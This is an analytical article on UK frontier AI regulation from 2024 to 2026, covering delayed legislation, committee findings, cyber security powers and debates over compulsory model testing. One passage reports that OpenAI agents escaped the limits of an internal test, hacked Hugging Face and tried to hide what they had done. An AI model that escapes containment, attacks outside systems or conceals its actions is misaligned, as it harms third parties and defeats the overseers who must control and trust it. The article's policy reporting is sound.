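The UK government argued that acting too soon could produce rules that failed to address the risks, quickly went out of date or stifled innovation. Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak had asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, similarly said in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* that the EU was legislating before it knew exactly what legislation it needed.

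Clark would have sped up regulation if companies were not following regulators' approach or if a gap in regulators' powers emerged. He expected the central function to watch for this. But the government had described such a gap in the response, so by Clark's own test there was some reason to move faster.

British start-ups reacted calmly. Sifted quoted Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, who found the balance between innovation and risk reassuring and warned against overregulating narrow uses such as reading mammograms. Emad Mostaque led Stability AI, one of the few British companies that the binding rules might have covered. He praised the plan to train regulators but did not comment specifically on the rules. Most start-ups would have had no new obligations, so their calm is not good evidence of how the affected developers would have reacted.

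Whittlestone and colleagues supported the targeted approach but thought the government was moving too slowly. They argued that delay also had drawbacks, because harms would continue, other countries would set the terms of regulation, and British businesses would not know which rules to expect. Their organisation had been advising the government on such rules since late 2022, and Jess Whittlestone was working at DSIT one day a week. These ties may help explain why they supported the approach, but they also make the criticism of its pace more notable.

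The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches data and AI, was more critical. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called the approach "all eyes, no hands" because the government could watch for risks but lacked the powers and resources to prevent them. He expected a law to take a year or longer to pass after it was proposed. If ministers waited for a serious failure to show that safeguards were inadequate, the public would remain exposed for at least another year.

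The strongest practical argument for caution was the size of the British market. Ritchie and colleagues warn that developers might leave the UK rather than accept demanding rules that they do not already follow elsewhere. But this risk is mainly a reason to keep the rules close to companies' existing commitments and to EU law, as they recommend. They also argue that most of the economic benefit of AI will come from its use, so modest duties on a few developers need not reduce growth much. Rules could also become outdated, as the debate about compute shows, but the government had already proposed adjustable thresholds to deal with this.

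Rogoyski doubted that the UK should wait for the risks to mature. He told the Science Media Centre that no legal obligations on AI providers would arrive before the general election, and that the next government would need months to decide what to do. He expected the whole process to take "a couple of years".

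## What became of the plan for a frontier AI law between 2024 and 2026?

By early December 2026, the UK still had no law specifically for frontier AI developers, although Labour had won the 2024 election promising one. Three prime ministers in turn relied on voluntary testing by AISI.

### The promises of February 2024

In the response, the UK government promised to discuss its open questions about frontier developers with experts over the following months and publish the findings in a series of discussion papers. By the end of 2024, it would also give an update on its thinking and revise *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide for companies it had published before the Bletchley summit. The guide covered nine practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and giving outsiders a way to report safety faults.

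There is no sign that the discussion papers, the update or the revised guide ever appeared. Sunak lost office in July 2024, five months after the response. Some of the work on company policies had continued at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. These promises partly made up for the missing guide, but not for the discussion papers, which were supposed to prepare for a law.

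According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in 2024 that AISI, which relied on voluntary access, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs considered refusing access a breach of the agreement at Bletchley, and wanted the next government to name any developers that had done so. Tech Monitor reported that they also asked what would trigger legislation, such as a model's performance or the compute used to train it. Under the conditions for legislating set out in the February 2024 response, developers' refusals counted in favour of a law.

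### Labour's plan

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), traces Labour's commitment to its 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws. But the speech said only that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and its list of bills did not include one on AI.

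That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year, make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

Labour's plan and the response covered much the same companies. The response explained more fully how to choose them, using thresholds for compute and capability, while Labour never published a draft bill or a threshold. Kyle was more definite about the companies' duties. He wanted to start with commitments they had already made, whereas the Conservatives had listed several possibilities without choosing between them. The two plans also differed on AISI, which the Conservatives had kept inside DSIT as a source of expertise.

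These similarities do not show that Labour took its plan from the response. On 4 February 2024, two days before DSIT published the response, Kyle told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one and make companies share their test results. Both parties were probably reacting to the same voluntary commitments made around the Bletchley summit. The evidence that Labour inherited AISI itself is better. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset".

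### The delays under Starmer

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had put it off until at least the summer. Its Labour sources said the government wanted to align with President Trump's administration and feared that regulation would make the UK less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

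The change of scope made the bill harder to pass, because covering copyright meant settling the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. That dispute had already ended the Conservatives' attempt at a voluntary code. A short bill on testing would have affected a few developers, most of which had already agreed to cooperate. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025 without introducing either version.

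Parliament did give ministers some related powers. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. By mid-October 2026, ministers had not used these powers, and the government had not introduced the frontier AI law it had promised. Officials under Starmer had also worked on compulsory testing before release, but the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this work had lapsed.

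### A new government and a summer of incidents

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) said that his changes scattered responsibility for technology policy across government and divided experts. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the department had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

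AI gained a more senior minister. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became minister for AI on 20 July with the right to attend Cabinet. He works in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

That same month, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of an internal test, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether existing rules on reporting such incidents were adequate.

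The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill ten days later. It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. Such a law would have been much broader than the one in Labour's manifesto and would have ended the UK's reliance on existing regulators alone. But the committee agreed with the response about where responsibility should lie, finding that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems.

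Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also asked about the government's plans. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more dismissive at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons, as reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), were that the UK lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

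John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owner, which a developer can avoid by obtaining licences. A more basic problem with Narayan's argument is that even a complete ban on training frontier models in Britain would not control models trained in California or China and then used in British hospitals.

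### The October measures and the cyber security clause

Narayan sounded readier to legislate on 12 October, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressing that laws achieve little without capable institutions. His example was Britain's first factory inspectorate, created in 1833 with four inspectors after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed. The example also supports a new law, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, while AISI has no general right to examine models.

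The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the measures announced that day. The government would:

- Extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to help find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems.
- Prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually deal with.
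- Examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- Support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.
- Explore stronger protection for essential services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including protection against AI systems that evade human control.

Most of these were plans to prepare or investigate, and none immediately placed a duty on developers. The bill was the most likely route to such a duty because it was already before Parliament. It would mainly toughen cyber security rules for services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

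Later that month the government added a clause on AI to the bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that the powers were very broad and that the government had introduced them at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

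The objection to the timing is reasonable, since these powers would significantly change the UK's approach. But Smith goes too far in suggesting that they would let the state regulate AI for the first time. Data protection and equality law already apply to AI, and the Crime and Policing Act had given ministers new powers earlier in the year.

On Smith's account, the clause would also select companies differently from the response, covering a model because an essential service depended on it rather than because it was highly capable. It could therefore include an older, weaker model and leave out a more powerful one. Both methods would probably reach most of the leading developers, because those developers sell to so many organisations. The difference matters more for models that a company uses only internally, since no essential service depends on them.

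The bill was still not law on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised that the government would pass it, with a further amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services.

### The ten gaps

Byrne's committee began a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October by questioning employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

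The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first findings on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI but identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. The government had touched on most of these subjects in 2024, as the comparison below shows.

| Gap identified in November 2026 | Position in the February 2024 response |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk | Asked which risks new rules should address |
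| No legal powers to access models | Relied on companies' pledges to AISI |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI would test models by agreement, without certifying them as safe |
| Too few controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Asked when a pause in development might be necessary |
| No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing before release |
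| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Encouraged companies to share information voluntarily |
| No power to restrict or stop the release of a model | Was exploring suggestions such as licences and permits |
| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Asked whether some capabilities should trigger controls on open release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Was still analysing who should be responsible |
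| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Not among its questions about frontier developers |

The committee proposed five kinds of remedy: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for people harmed by AI, criminal penalties for harmful misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. It thought all five might be necessary and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

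A general duty to prevent harm would adapt to changes in technology better than a list of technical requirements. But developers would need to know how much effort was enough, and the definitions of acceptable risk are missing. Without them, a regulator or court would have to set the limits case by case.

On 20 November, the government rejected the main idea of the human rights committee's September report. Its reply emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

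### International agreement first

Burnham gave a much stronger warning about frontier AI on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that he had just received a letter from AISI, whose experts believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Companies were already using AI to help build their next models. Burnham also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

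Burnham proposed four principles: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' safety work, and AI should be used for good. The UK will preside over the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

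Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. But he asked whether the companies would follow them, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

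Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. He gave no timetable for a bill. The journalist Shehab Khan objected that "Principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

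There is a good case for seeking international agreement, because openly released models cross borders easily and the largest developers are abroad. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not legally binding, so even after a successful compact, governments would need national laws to force companies to comply. If Britain waited for the summit before starting on its own law, it would be starting almost four years after the response.

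### Would a UK-only law cost Britain access to new models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the most direct case against a British law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported that he opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the models if it imposed this duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

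A developer that considered British rules too costly could launch later in the UK. This is a serious concern because Britain increasingly needs the models for its own defence. The October pilots used frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, and attackers may have the same tools.

Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its figure. The EU has binding rules for developers, and its figure was only four percentage points higher, which suggests that regulation may delay some releases without cutting off a country's access to models. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies would lose less by withholding models from it.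 Even one long delay could matter if it affected the best model for cyber defence.

Voluntary access has also proved fragile. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, even though Britain had no frontier AI law. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the administration had reversed this decision. A law might not have secured access either, since American companies could have faced conflicting demands from the two governments and kept their models out of Britain.

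Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, but the likely drawbacks depend on the terms. Compulsory testing could delay a launch, especially if AISI had too few staff to test every model quickly. A duty to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers would not make companies wait for approval. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory testing than against several of the committee's other proposals.

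The day before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent testing before commercial release to become an established requirement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that she compared it with safety checks for aviation and medicines. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI globally each year with AISI's annual budget of £80 million. Her comparison with medicines is relevant to Reynolds's argument because drug companies need approval to sell a medicine in Britain and still seek it, although they sometimes launch in larger markets first.
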